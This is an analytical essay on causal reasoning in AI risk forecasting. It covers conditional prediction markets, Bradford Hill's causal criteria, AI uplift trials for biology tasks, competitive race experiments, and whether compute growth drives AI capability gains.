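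An easier option is to place the condition well before the outcome. Someone who wants to know whether a company should fire its chief executive can ask what the share price will be in two years if the board fires them next month. A later fall in the share price can't have caused the firing. But Dynomight points out that a common cause can still affect both. If a new owner is rumoured to hate the chief executive enough to wreck the company, a firing would confirm the rumour, and traders would expect the shares to fall even if the chief executive was terrible. In the pause example, counting only damage after the pause would exclude the accident that prompted it, but not further accidents with the same origin.

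In *Mantic Monday* (January 2026), Scott Alexander describes a more ingenious way of using time, in which people bet on what the conditional prices will be the day before the decision rather than on the outcome itself. In his example, the economy grows 3 percentage points more under Democrats than under Republicans, whatever else happens. There is a 25% chance of an oil discovery, which would add 5 points to growth under either party and raise the Republicans' chance of winning from 50% to 90%. Ordinary conditional markets would predict growth of 5.3% under Democrats and 3.9% under Republicans, a gap of 1.4 points. By the day before the election, everyone knows whether there is oil, and the gap is 3 points either way. Today's bets on those later prices should therefore average 6.25% and 3.25%, which preserves the correct gap.

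The same method would price coin B in Bailey's market at 59 cents. The method fails if voters act on something that traders don't know the day before the election, such as millions of people's private sense of how they are doing financially. It also needs a known decision date, such as election day. A pause that Congress might pass after a shock has no such date.

Forecasters can also condition on the common cause. For the chief executive, they could run four markets, one for each combination of fired or kept and recession or no recession. For the pause, they would compare futures with and without a pause, separately for those with a shock and those without. In the invented numbers above, the risk after a shock is 62% with a pause and 70% without, so the pause lowers the risk by 8 points. But none of the 970 futures without a shock has a pause, so forecasters can't make the comparison for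 the futures that matter most to someone considering a pause today.

Dynomight dislikes this remedy for more general reasons: the answer depends on how one defines a recession, and one has to control for everything that influences both the decision and the outcome, but for nothing that the decision influences. If a pause works by giving companies time to test their models, comparing futures with equal amounts of testing will miss the benefit. Deciding what evidence would justify a set of controls is part of the broader question of when to draw a causal arrow.

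Sometimes events come close to randomising a decision by themselves. Hanson's *Conditional Close-Election Markets* (2011) proposes markets that pay out only if a given party wins a very close election. When a handful of votes decides the result, which party wins is weak evidence about the state of the country. Six of the 57 US presidential elections up to then had a margin below 1%, so a bet on one party winning such an election would have about a 5% chance of counting. Dynomight warns that a narrow result can have its own effects. If one candidate would dispute a narrow defeat and set off riots, the other candidate will look more dangerous in these markets than they would be after a clear win. Close votes on AI policy are even rarer, so forecasters can't count on one happening.

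### FutureSearch's decision forecasts

FutureSearch's own remedy is the "decision forecast", which gives a separate probability for each option open to a decision-maker. The instructions tell the AI forecaster to imagine being in the room with that person, who will decide soon, and to count all the consequences, including how others react. FutureSearch's *Decision*, the product's documentation, adds that the forecaster should reason about what the choice causes and never about what it would reveal. Users can replace these assumptions, for example by specifying that a donation is anonymous. For conditions that the user only observes, FutureSearch's *Forecast Conditional Scenarios* still recommends an ordinary conditional forecast.

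The company says that this works only under four conditions, which it derives from experience and not from theory:

- A specific person decides. With a committee, the forecaster starts to wonder what made its members agree.
- That person supplies the context. This also brings the forecaster closer to knowing what the decision-maker knows, as Hanson's rule requires.
- The decision is soon, so that little new information can influence it.
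- The decision is hard to undo. Otherwise "no pause this month" may just mean a pause next month.

Grants fit these conditions well. A donation is normally evidence that a project will succeed, because the donor wouldn't have funded it otherwise, as a FutureSearch employee explains in *Using forecasts to inform donation decisions*. A decision forecast is supposed to ignore that evidence. In *Forecasting the outcomes of philanthropic grants*, FutureSearch applied the method to 18 AI safety proposals at three funding levels each. For the campaign group ControlAI, the forecast outcome was 250 parliamentarians outside the US publicly supporting its statements by the end of 2028. The probability was 39% with no donation, 54% with $250,000 and 70% with $1 million. Across the 18 proposals, full funding raised the forecast probability by 3 to 31 percentage points.

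FutureSearch treats these differences as causal effects, but it sells the product and has no results yet to support that reading. The outcomes won't be known until the end of 2028, and even then they will show what happened at only one level of funding for each project. The company points to its forecaster's record on thousands of other questions, but accuracy on ordinary questions doesn't establish accuracy about effects. When FutureSearch gave the same inputs and causal instructions to Claude Code, an AI agent from Anthropic, the resulting forecasts sometimes differed widely from its own. For the GPAI Policy Lab, which works on technical proofs of how an AI model was trained, Claude Code's estimate of the chance of success without a donation was 28%, compared with FutureSearch's 11%. This 17-point gap is slightly larger than the 16 points that FutureSearch expects full funding to add.

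The pause fails most of the four conditions because Congress is not a single decision-maker, may act at any time or never, and can repeal what it passes. FutureSearch says it did not fix this example.

A survey could still get closer to an effect by describing the situation up to the decision. It might ask forecasters to suppose that the Senate votes on a pause on a stated date, that there has been no serious AI incident in the previous year, and that the result depends on one undecided senator. They would then estimate the chance of billion-dollar damage after that date, first assuming the pause becomes law and then assuming it doesn't. Forecasters would still wonder how the Senate came to be so evenly split without an incident, but whatever explanation they imagined would apply to both estimates. But a pause might work differently in that unusual situation than after a shock, which is when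 Opus 5 thought Congress would be most likely to pass one.

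## What evidence justifies treating a link as one-way influence?

The best evidence for a causal arrow is a randomised experiment, but nobody can randomise the pace of AI progress. Epidemiologists had the same problem with smoking, because they couldn't assign people to smoke for thirty years. In *The Environment and Disease* (1965), the statistician Austin Bradford Hill listed nine "viewpoints" from which to examine an association before calling it causal. For him, the decisive question was whether changing A would change how often B happens, and a causal arrow from A to B means that it would.

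Six questions, most of which overlap with Hill's list, can help a modeller decide whether to draw a one-way arrow from A to B. The early ones are usually easy to answer, and a "no" to one of them can make the rest unnecessary.

| Question | Hill's closest viewpoints |
|---|---|
| Can one describe an outside change to A that reaches B only through A? | Experiment |
| Does A come before B at the time scale of the model? | Temporality |
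| Is there a stated mechanism with intermediate steps that someone can check? | Plausibility, coherence |
| Does the dependence survive when one holds likely common causes fixed? | Strength, specificity |
| Does B respond in proportion to A, and in different settings? | Biological gradient, consistency |
| Is any influence from B back to A weak or slow enough to ignore? | None |

Hill's remaining viewpoint is analogy. After thalidomide, for example, he would have accepted weaker evidence that another drug taken in pregnancy was harmful. *Assessing causality in epidemiology* (Shimonovich, Pearce and colleagues, 2020) compared the nine viewpoints with causal diagrams and two other modern approaches, and found that the viewpoints overlap with these approaches.

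Hill's list of nine considerations became famous as a checklist, but *The Bradford Hill considerations on causality* points out that he never meant it to be one. He wrote that none of the nine can prove causation and none is indispensable. According to *The missed lessons of Sir Austin Bradford Hill*, people who teach the list as a checklist offer no method for deciding when to tick an item or what to conclude from the ticked items.

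One of Hill's own cases shows why it would be a mistake to just count how many criteria are met. Among about a thousand workers and pensioners of a Welsh nickel refinery, 16 died of lung cancer and 11 of cancer of the nasal sinuses in ten years. Hill would have expected one death from lung cancer and less than one from sinus cancer. Deaths from other causes were about normal. Nobody had identified the substance responsible or repeated the study elsewhere, but Hill had no doubt that the work was dangerous. Likewise, very strong evidence on one of the six questions can make up for weak evidence on another. But if nobody can describe a change to A, or if B comes first, there is no case for an arrow from A to B.

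### Applying the questions

The philosopher James Woodward set out conditions for a clean outside change to A, or intervention, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* explains. The intervention must take full control of A, affect B only through A, and leave B's other causes as they were. It also must not result from anything that affects B by another route. An experimenter who looks up the air pressure and sets a barometer's needle to match breaks this last condition. The needle will still predict storms, but only because the experimenter set it to match the pressure. A drug trial can break the condition that the intervention affect B only through A, because patients may recover from expecting the treatment to work, even if the drug does nothing.

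The change to A doesn't have to be one that anybody could make. We can say that the moon causes tides, although nobody can move it, because we can use physics to predict how the tides would change if it moved. In AI risk models, the hardest condition to meet is often that the change affects B only through A. If a government split up a leading AI company to increase competition, it might also scatter the company's safety team. A fall in safety effort would then not show that competition caused it.

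This test may seem circular, since recognising an intervention requires causal knowledge. Woodward answers that it requires knowledge of *other* links, such as the effect of the split on the safety team, but not of the link being tested.

On timing, Hill asked "which is the cart and which the horse?" A diet might lead to a disease, or the early stages of the disease might change what people eat. Variables that cover the same period, such as AI regulation by 2030 and AI accidents by 2030, have no order until the modeller splits that period into shorter ones. Expectations can also make a later event seem to cause an earlier one. For example, a company might cut its testing in March because it expects a rival's release in April. The expectation is the cause, so it needs its own variable.

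Hill thought a plausible mechanism was helpful but didn't insist on one, because plausibility depends on what people know at the time. He cited a 19th-century essayist who thought it absurd that a ship's passenger might blame vermin for his typhus, though lice do spread the disease. In AI risk, the more common problem is that plausible mechanisms are too easy to find. Strict rules might reduce accidents by forcing companies to test, or increase them by driving development to countries with lax rules.

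A mechanism is evidence of one-way influence if someone can check its steps. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) divide the risk of cyberattacks into the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance that each tactic works, and the damage per successful attack. They estimate these first without AI and then with it. A claim that AI increases damage by attracting more attackers can then be checked by seeing whether the number of attackers rises. They don't claim that the method works for diffuse risks such as disruption of the labour market.

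A modeller can check for a common cause by holding it fixed and seeing whether the dependence remains. In the running example, if the race between companies is the common cause, holding it fixed removes the whole 8-point gap between the risk with rapid progress and the risk without it.

Holding the race fixed works only if the modeller can measure the race well. Suppose they rely on press reports, which are right about whether there is a race 80% of the time. In futures where the press reports a race, the risk is 10.7% with rapid progress and 4.1% without. In the other futures, it is 7.9% and 1.3%. The gap has shrunk only from 8 points to 6.6, even though rapid progress has no effect on the risk in this example. And if rapid progress sets off the race, holding the race fixed hides the effect that progress has on risk through the race.

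Hill put strength of association first on his list because strong associations are harder to explain away. Smokers died of lung cancer at nine to ten times the rate of non-smokers. Any hidden cause would have had to be so closely tied to smoking that someone should have noticed it. Smokers died of coronary thrombosis at most twice as often as non-smokers, and it was much easier to imagine that diet or lack of exercise was responsible.

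A common cause can explain a fivefold difference in risk by itself only if it is at least five times as common in futures with rapid progress as in the others. The race meets this condition, since it occurs in 90% of futures with rapid progress and 10% of the rest. But Hill's ratios came from counting deaths, while the running example's 10% and 2% are based on expert judgements. A large gap between two such judgements may only reflect how firmly the experts already believe that rapid progress raises the risk.

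Evidence that an effect grows with its supposed cause also supports treating a link as one-way influence. Each year, lung cancer killed 0.07 in every 1,000 non-smoking doctors, 0.57 of those who smoked up to 14 cigarettes a day, 1.39 of those who smoked 15 to 24, and 2.27 of those who smoked more. But a common cause that varies in intensity can produce the same pattern, and some real influences don't show it. For example, a slightly better AI model may make no difference until it is good enough to be useful.

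When judging whether a relation holds across settings, Hill gave more weight to similar results from different methods than to exact repetitions. His example was a study that asked patients awaiting surgery for ulcers or hernias about recent troubles at home. Surgery for a perforated ulcer can't wait, but someone whose wife has just left may postpone a hernia operation, so the ulcer patients would report more troubles however often researchers repeated the study. Likewise, surveying the same AI experts five times doesn't test a relation in five different settings.

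None of Hill's viewpoints deals directly with influence in both directions. Suppose a 10% rise in A raises B by 5%, and the rise in B raises A by a further 0.5%. After many rounds of this, A has risen by about 10.5%, and the extra half point is too small to matter in most forecasts. If the rise in B instead raised A by a further 5%, A would end up about 20% higher, and a model with a one-way link would leave out half of that rise. A strong return influence can still be ignored if it takes five years to act and the model covers only one year.

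### Access to a model and the ability to cause harm

Researchers can easily give some people access to an AI model and deny it to others. Studies that compare the two groups are called *uplift studies*, and they are the closest thing in AI risk research to a clinical trial.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) reports a randomized trial from the summer of 2025. The researchers asked 153 people with little laboratory experience to attempt five tasks that together model the work of producing a virus. They randomly assigned 77 people to use AI models and the internet, and the other 76 to use only the internet. After eight weeks, four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) had completed the core tasks.

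Random assignment satisfies the condition that nothing influences both access and success by separate routes. The trial met Woodward's other conditions less fully. Four people in the internet group admitted they had occasionally used AI, though excluding them did not change the conclusions. Participants also knew whether they had AI, so their expectations could have affected their work, as in the drug example.

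The trial doesn't show that access to AI has no effect. Hill complained that researchers far too often deduce "no difference" from "no significant difference". With only nine successes, the data are compatible with AI reducing the chance of success by three quarters or raising it 2.6-fold. Participants with AI did better at 21 of 22 intermediate steps. A post hoc analysis pooling all the tasks estimated that AI makes success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62.

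The effect was much larger for tasks done on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (95% range 2.63 to 6.87). The study's design was weaker, because ten of the 57 participants alternated between working with AI and without it. Even so, there is good evidence that access to AI helps people work out what to do, and much less evidence that it helps them do it in a laboratory. A modeller should treat these as two separate variables.

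Checking the intermediate steps has already changed the interpretation of the laboratory trial. In one task, participants had to choose materials before doing the work by hand. By the original count, 56 people with AI requested the right materials but only 12 succeeded, which suggested that a lack of hands-on skill was the main obstacle. Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, went through the laboratory notebooks and found that only 29 had used the right materials and method. The success rate for the hands-on part could therefore be as high as 41% (12 out of 29) instead of 21% (12 of 56). People who choose well may also be better in the laboratory, so the others might have succeeded less often even with the right materials. Still, the AI models had often given wrong advice, including mistakes that 2026 models no longer make.

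The size of the effect therefore depends on the model. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends treating a single trial as evidence about one combination of model, task and users. This matters a lot in AI because four new frontier models came out during the laboratory trial, according to METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models. There are also signs that the effect grows as models become more capable. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists two trials from 2024 that found no significant uplift, and a later one that found uplift ratios of 1.70 for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and 2.53 for its more capable Opus 4.

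Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, classifies the use of AI to make such weapons as a linear risk, meaning one without feedback loops. Some influence does run the other way, because evidence that a model increases people's abilities can lead a company to restrict access. Zhang and colleagues mention that uplift trials contributed to Anthropic's decision to put Opus 4 under a stricter safety standard. A one-way arrow from access to ability is still justified for a forecast about a particular model over the next few months, but a forecast to 2030 has to include the companies' responses. The trials don't measure how many people want to cause harm, so the step from ability to actual harm needs separate evidence.

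### Competition and safety effort

The usual argument that competition reduces safety is that a company that fears losing to a rival will release its models sooner and test them less. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) accepts that this can happen but warns that competition doesn't always reduce safety. Legal liability, coordination between companies and the benefits of reliable systems can all encourage safety instead. A modeller therefore needs evidence for the sign of the effect as well as its size.

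Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, used a two-player race game. In each round, a player could choose safe development and advance one step, or unsafe development and advance one and a half steps for higher pay. Unsafe choices raised the player's risk of a setback if they won or tied the race. Players were more likely to choose unsafe development after their opponent had done so, and in one of the main analyses the odds were about 1.9 times as high. They also tended to choose it more when they were behind, but this effect was only just significant in one analysis and not in another.

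Fernández Domingos and Han conclude that policy should aim to reduce competitive pressure. But every pair competed under the same rules, so the experiment doesn't show how people would behave with less competition. The researchers also didn't control who was behind. That depended on earlier choices, because a player falls behind by choosing safe development while the opponent chooses unsafe development. That dependence probably doesn't explain the result, since cautious players would tend to fall behind and then stay cautious. Still, giving randomly chosen players a head start would better test the effect of being behind, and having some people play alone would better test the effect of competition.

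The evidence supports a one-way link from a rival's behaviour to a company's safety effort more strongly than one from competition in general. Safety effort also may not change in proportion to competition. The paper cites earlier economic work in which innovation first rises and then falls as competition increases, and safety effort might follow a similar pattern.

Safety effort also influences competition, and that influence is hard to ignore here. In the game, a player lost half a step with every safe choice against an unsafe opponent. In reality, a company that tests for three extra months gives its rivals three months to catch up, which intensifies the race. A one-way arrow from competition to safety effort could therefore work for a single product launch, but a model covering several years needs a loop.

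### Takeoff speed and alignment difficulty

*Takeoff speed* is how quickly AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. *Alignment difficulty* is how hard it is to make such systems reliably do what their developers intend. Suppose a survey finds that experts who expect a fast takeoff also expect alignment to be hard. A modeller might draw an arrow from speed to difficulty, because a fast takeoff leaves less time for research.

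Faster AI development leaves less time to solve alignment, which makes a solution in time less likely but doesn't make the problem itself harder. A modeller should therefore have one variable for the problem's difficulty and another for whether researchers solve it before a solution is needed. An arrow from speed to the second variable is reasonable because one can easily describe an outside change to speed, such as a limit on computing power, that affects this variable by changing the time available.

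If the difficulty of the problem is a fact about how learning systems work, it is unclear what it would mean to change it from outside. We would have to imagine different facts about learning, which would probably change takeoff speed too. It is also unclear which variable comes first, because only the discovery of these facts has a date.

Not everyone would accept this as a reason to leave out the arrow. The encyclopedia distinguishes Woodward's interventions from Pearl's, which let a modeller set a variable to a new value without saying how that could happen. The modeller could set alignment difficulty to "easy" and calculate the result, but without a coherent description of the change, nobody could say what would make that result right or wrong.

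Takeoff speed and alignment difficulty may be correlated only because both depend on how AI works. Perhaps a few simple insights are enough to turn a modest system into a very powerful one. Takeoff would then tend to be fast, and tests on earlier systems would reveal little about later ones, which would make alignment hard. As an invented example, suppose there is a 30% chance that AI works this way. If it does, takeoff has a 70% chance of being fast and alignment has an 80% chance of being hard. If not, the chances are 20% and 40%. Observing a fast takeoff then raises the probability that alignment is hard from 52% to 64%, but a policy that slows takeoff leaves it at 52%.

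### The cost of being wrong

A modeller can draw a false arrow or leave out a real one. In the running example, if the arrow from progress to catastrophe is false, a government that slows progress would expect risk to fall from 3.6% to 2%. The risk wouldn't fall, and people would lose whatever benefits faster progress would have brought. If the arrow is real and the modeller leaves it out, the government may reject a policy that would have prevented 16 catastrophes in every 1,000 possible futures.

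Hill thought that evidence should be judged on its merits, regardless of the consequences, but that the amount needed for action should depend on how much harm a mistake would do. He would restrict a drug for morning sickness on slight evidence, because being wrong would do little harm. He would want very strong evidence before making people give up smoking or the fatty and sugary foods they like.

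A modeller can keep these two judgements apart by giving the arrow a probability. Suppose there is a 25% chance that the arrow from progress to catastrophe is right, and a 75% chance that the race explains the whole correlation. Preventing rapid progress would then reduce the risk by 0.4 percentage points on average, a quarter of the 1.6 points expected if the arrow were certain. For a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity, that could still justify an expensive policy, but not telling the government that the risk will fall to 2%.

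Forecasters who doubt that a link is one-way influence should still model the dependence between the two events. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) reports that published AI risk estimates tend to overlook dependencies between events. In the running example, treating rapid progress and catastrophe as independent would understate the chance of both happening by nearly two thirds. That error matters even if nobody uses the forecast to choose a policy.

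### A decision rule

For two variables that move together, the modeller should try the six questions in both directions and then choose one of four outcomes:

- Draw a one-way arrow from A to B if one can describe a clean outside change to A, A comes first, and any return influence is negligible over the period of the forecast. There should also be an experiment, a mechanism with some checked steps, or a dependence too strong for any likely common cause to explain.
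- Use a common cause if one can name something that precedes and influences both variables, and holding it fixed removes most of the dependence. If a substantial part remains despite good measurement, consider adding an arrow as well.
- Use a loop if there is a good case for an arrow in each direction and both influences are strong and fast enough to matter within the period.
- Leave the dependence unexplained if the evidence doesn't support any of these. The model keeps the conditional probabilities, but nobody should use them to predict the effect of a policy. The Forecasting Research Institute's 10% and 2% belong here, at least until someone asks the same experts what the risk would be if governments had imposed the slower pace.

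## Does computing power drive AI capability or only grow alongside it?

Training an AI model with more computing power ("compute") generally makes it more capable. It is much less clear whether growth in compute determines how fast AI progresses. This matters to forecasters because the growth of compute may slow by about 2030. AI progress will slow with it if compute determines the rate of progress, but could continue as before if the two have mostly grown side by side.

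The usual measure of capability in this debate is METR's *time horizon*, the time a skilled human needs for tasks that an AI model completes half the time. AI models are typically several times faster than humans on the tasks they complete. METR explains the calculation in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. It times professionals on tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, runs an AI model on the same tasks, and fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the human time. The horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take humans between 90 minutes and three hours, it always completed about a third, never completed another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

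### Two rules that fit the same data

According to METR (2026), the time horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, or grew about 3.3-fold a year. METR fits this as a trend in calendar time. Calendar time is a proxy for whatever else has been growing, such as compute or the number of researchers, because the passage of time doesn't itself make models more capable.

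Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, propose that growth in compute drives growth in the time horizon. Using OpenAI's tax filings and data from the research group Epoch AI, they estimated that the compute OpenAI used for research and training grew exponentially from 2018 to 2025, at nearly the same rate as the time horizon.

Two rules therefore fit the past about equally well. One is that the horizon doubles every seven months, and the other is that it doubles whenever compute doubles. As with sea levels in Venice and bread prices in London, the trends in compute and the horizon alone can't show whether one drives the other. The rules give different forecasts only if compute starts to grow faster or slower. If it starts to double every 14 months, the first rule still predicts that the horizon will double every seven months, while the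 second predicts that it will double every 14.

### From compute to time horizon

Whitfill and colleagues give compute two ways to influence the horizon. The first is through training. Let C be the compute used to train a model and A a multiplier for how much the developer's algorithms get out of it. Their product is *effective compute*, and the horizon Y is some function of it:

Y = F(A × C)

The second way is through research. Developers find better algorithms by running experiments, which use experimental compute, E. The paper borrows a standard equation from the economics of ideas:

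rate of change of A ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here λ measures how much additional experiments help, and β measures how much harder new ideas become to find as algorithms improve. Dividing both sides by A shows that the growth rate of A is proportional to E^λ / A^β. If E grows steadily, the growth rate of A adjusts until A^β grows as fast as E^λ, and A then grows at λ/β times the rate of E. At the rate compute has been growing, this adjustment takes only months.

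If training and experiments each take a constant share of total compute, the two influences combine into one equation:

growth rate of Y = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth rate of total compute

The number γ is the percentage by which the horizon rises when effective compute rises by 1%. Both growth rates were constant from 2019 to 2025, so γ must have been constant too. If it stays constant, halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of the horizon. (These are logarithmic rates, so going from fourfold to twofold growth a year counts as halving.)

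Whitfill and colleagues assume in their two starting equations that compute is the cause, so the derivation doesn't prove it. The trends only help them work out the shape of F.

### A test within model families

The first influence is testable because developers often release a family of models that share the same algorithms but differ in size. Whitfill and colleagues used Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. If γ is constant, plotting horizon against training compute on logarithmic scales should give straight lines with the same slope. The team had 30 data points from several benchmarks and inferred most of the horizons from scores. They also measured the Llama models on METR's own tasks, though less carefully than METR usually does.

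A single slope fitted well. Once each combination of model family and benchmark had its own starting level, the slope explained 90.6% of the remaining variation (a "shared-slope R²" of 0.906). The largest models fell somewhat below the line, possibly because Meta trained all sizes of Llama on the same data, which changed the ratio of data to model size. Replacing the actual compute with the least that could have achieved the same training result raised the R² to 0.949.

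Comparing models within a family gives much better evidence of causation than two rising trends, because the algorithms and the developer stay the same while compute varies over a wide range. The estimated γ is about 0.45, so ten times the training compute makes the horizon about 2.8 times as long. Whitfill and colleagues don't consider the test decisive, because it covers only two families and the lines still flatten slightly at the top.

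A bigger limitation is that the test does not cover the second influence, from experimental compute to better algorithms. With the values they use for γ and λ/β, this influence accounts for about half of the total effect of compute.

A rough calculation shows how much depends on the untested half. Suppose training compute has been growing fourfold a year and algorithms have been improving 3.5-fold a year. The second figure is the paper's estimate, with a 95% range from about 2 to 37. If γ is 0.454, the horizon then doubles every seven months, as it actually did. The table gives the doubling time if compute growth halves to twofold a year.

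| What compute influences | Improvement in algorithms per year | Doubling time of the horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (the time trend continues) | Not modelled | 7 months |
| Training only | 3.5-fold | 9.4 months |
| Training and algorithmic progress | 1.9-fold | 14 months |

The family comparison is good evidence against the first row, but it can't help to choose between the second and the third.

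### What the arrow does to the forecast

Whitfill and colleagues base their forecast on the third row. For future compute, they use OpenAI's projections of its spending up to 2030 and assume growth then continues at the 2029–2030 rate. In this projection, compute keeps growing at about its past rate until around 2028, then more slowly.

AI would reach one-month tasks at 50% reliability in 2029 if the old time trend continued, but in 2033 with the compute slowdown. At 80% reliability, the slowdown would delay one-month tasks by seven years, because AI reaches them later and more of the remaining progress falls in the slow period. One-week tasks at 50% reliability come sooner, so the slowdown would delay them by only about two years.

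These delays could be underestimates. When Whitfill and colleagues allowed γ to fall as compute rises, the fit within the families improved slightly, to 0.972, and the estimated delay for one-week tasks grew from two years to seven.

### The assumption about research labour

The forecast depends on the assumption that only more experimental compute can speed up the search for better algorithms, and that adding research labour, whether human or AI, makes no difference. Whitfill and colleagues make this assumption mainly because it is plausible and simplifies the mathematics. The assumption rules out a *software-only singularity*, in which AI improves its own software faster and faster without needing more compute. They accept that their forecast no longer applies if one begins.

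An appendix adds human researchers as a second input to algorithmic progress. Labour gets about two thirds of the weight and compute one third, and OpenAI's staff grows 1.6-fold a year. Halving compute growth then cuts the horizon's growth by about 45% instead of 50%. The change is small because staff numbers have grown much more slowly than compute. But this calculation counts only human researchers, and the labour of AI systems that do research could grow far faster.

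Which figure applies also depends on why compute slows. Investment pays for both chips and researchers, so it is a common cause of compute and labour. If investors pull back, both slow down, and the full 50% is about right. If a government limits chips while companies go on hiring, only compute slows, and 45% is the better estimate. The estimate is therefore 5 points higher for an observed slowdown than for an imposed one.

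### Did compute grow fast enough to explain 2026?

The horizon is no longer growing at its old rate. In METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) put the doubling time at about 3.6 months, or tenfold growth a year. Errors in the human task times probably don't explain the change. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data with more uncertainty about those times, and the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation. METR may have used stronger professionals for the harder tasks, a possible bias that remains untested.

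If the horizon grows in proportion to compute, compute growth must have risen from roughly 3.3-fold to tenfold a year. OpenAI's projection contained no such jump. Direct evidence of compute growth is scarce. Anthropic published a snapshot of how it divides its compute in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, but data from one point in time can't show a growth rate.

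The most relevant investigation is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to the summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before on well-defined tasks, and METR is confident that faster growth in training compute is not the reason. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI helping with the research. The size of the acceleration is uncertain, ranging from 1.1-fold to 2.9-fold depending on how one analyses the benchmarks. Outsiders also can't check the explanation, because Anthropic redacted the reasons for crediting AI, as *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) notes. Cotra works at METR but did not work on this assessment.

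Training compute is only part of total compute. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that if AI makes researchers more productive, a company has a strong incentive to give them more compute for experiments. In his model, software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. If both inputs grow in proportion, compute accounts for 45% of their joint effect, which would reduce AI's share of the acceleration from 80% to about 44%. However, he infers the increase in compute from Anthropic's incentives rather than from measurements over time.

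METR and Tadepalli could both be right, because they may be answering different questions. If Anthropic bought more compute because AI had made its researchers more productive, the effect of that compute is part of the total effect of AI help, and anyone estimating what would have happened without AI help should include it. Predicting what a limit on research compute would achieve requires Tadepalli's split.

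Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, accepts METR's explanation and concludes that compute cannot be as tight a constraint on research as some economists believe. If it were, additional labour could not have doubled the pace. He still thinks compute could become the constraint later.

Part of the speed-up came too early for this explanation. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) estimates doubling times of about 210 days historically, 185 in 2024 and 135 in 2025. Epoch AI dates a 40% acceleration in METR's horizon to October 2024. This is a problem for Whitfill and colleagues' derivation, which requires the horizon to have grown at a constant rate up to 2025. If the horizon's growth sped up while compute growth didn't, either γ changed or something else contributed.

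A likely candidate is the arrival of *reasoning models*, which developers train by reinforcement learning to work through a problem in writing before they answer. The blogger nostalgebraist notes in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread begun in 2024) that progress sped up about twofold for OpenAI's models in 2024 and for Anthropic's in late 2025. Perhaps each company got a single boost when it scaled up reinforcement learning. Epoch AI also finds in *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) that separate trends for reasoning models and other models fit METR's horizons best. But it warns that several changes came at about the same time, including heavier use of reinforcement learning and more compute for running the models. Whitfill and colleagues leave the compute for running models out of their estimates.

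On this account, compute could still be driving progress even if its total grew no faster than before. A company that moves compute from an older training method to a more productive one gets better models from the same chips. The boost is temporary, because the compute used for reinforcement learning can't grow faster than total compute forever. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post about METR's January 2026 revision, estimated that horizons were growing about tenfold a year and predicted that this growth would slow in 2026 or 2027 for this reason. METR's November figure is still tenfold a year.

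Total compute probably didn't speed up enough to explain the new trend by itself. Reinforcement learning or AI researchers may have increased the pace, but a shortage of compute could still reduce it. A modeller should therefore keep the causal link from compute to capability and treat algorithmic progress as a separate variable, influenced by both labour and compute. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* describes how more capable AI brings in revenue that pays for more compute, so a model covering several years would also need a link from capability to compute.

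The choice of driver now changes the forecast by about six years. Kinniment and colleagues report horizons of up to 27 hours for public models. If a month of work is about 170 hours, one-month tasks are fewer than three doublings away, and at 3.6 months per doubling AI would reach them in the second half of 2027. The compute-based forecast from a year earlier was 2033. Even if the 2027 date is right, it applies to well-specified benchmark tasks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared estimates based on METR's measure with OpenAI's and Google's data on real work inside the companies. At 80% reliability, the estimates were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. A risk model that needs AI to carry out long real-world projects should not assume that this will happen as soon as the benchmark horizon reaches a month.

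## How should variables that share a cause be modelled?

Investment pays for both chips and researchers, so compute and research labour tend to grow together even if neither affects the other. A forecaster needs to model this correlation without making either variable a cause of the other. Treating correlated variables as independent can make a forecast badly wrong. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, imagine ten AI safety techniques, each of which fails 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, all ten techniques fail together once in ten billion times. If the techniques always fail in the same conditions, they all fail together 10% of the time, so nine of them add no protection.

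Failures of real safeguards are probably correlated, but not perfectly. A modeller can give the shared cause its own variable, set a correlation between the failures without modelling its cause, or calculate the highest risk that any form of dependence could produce. Engineers who assess nuclear reactors have long used a simple version of the first method.

### The beta factor

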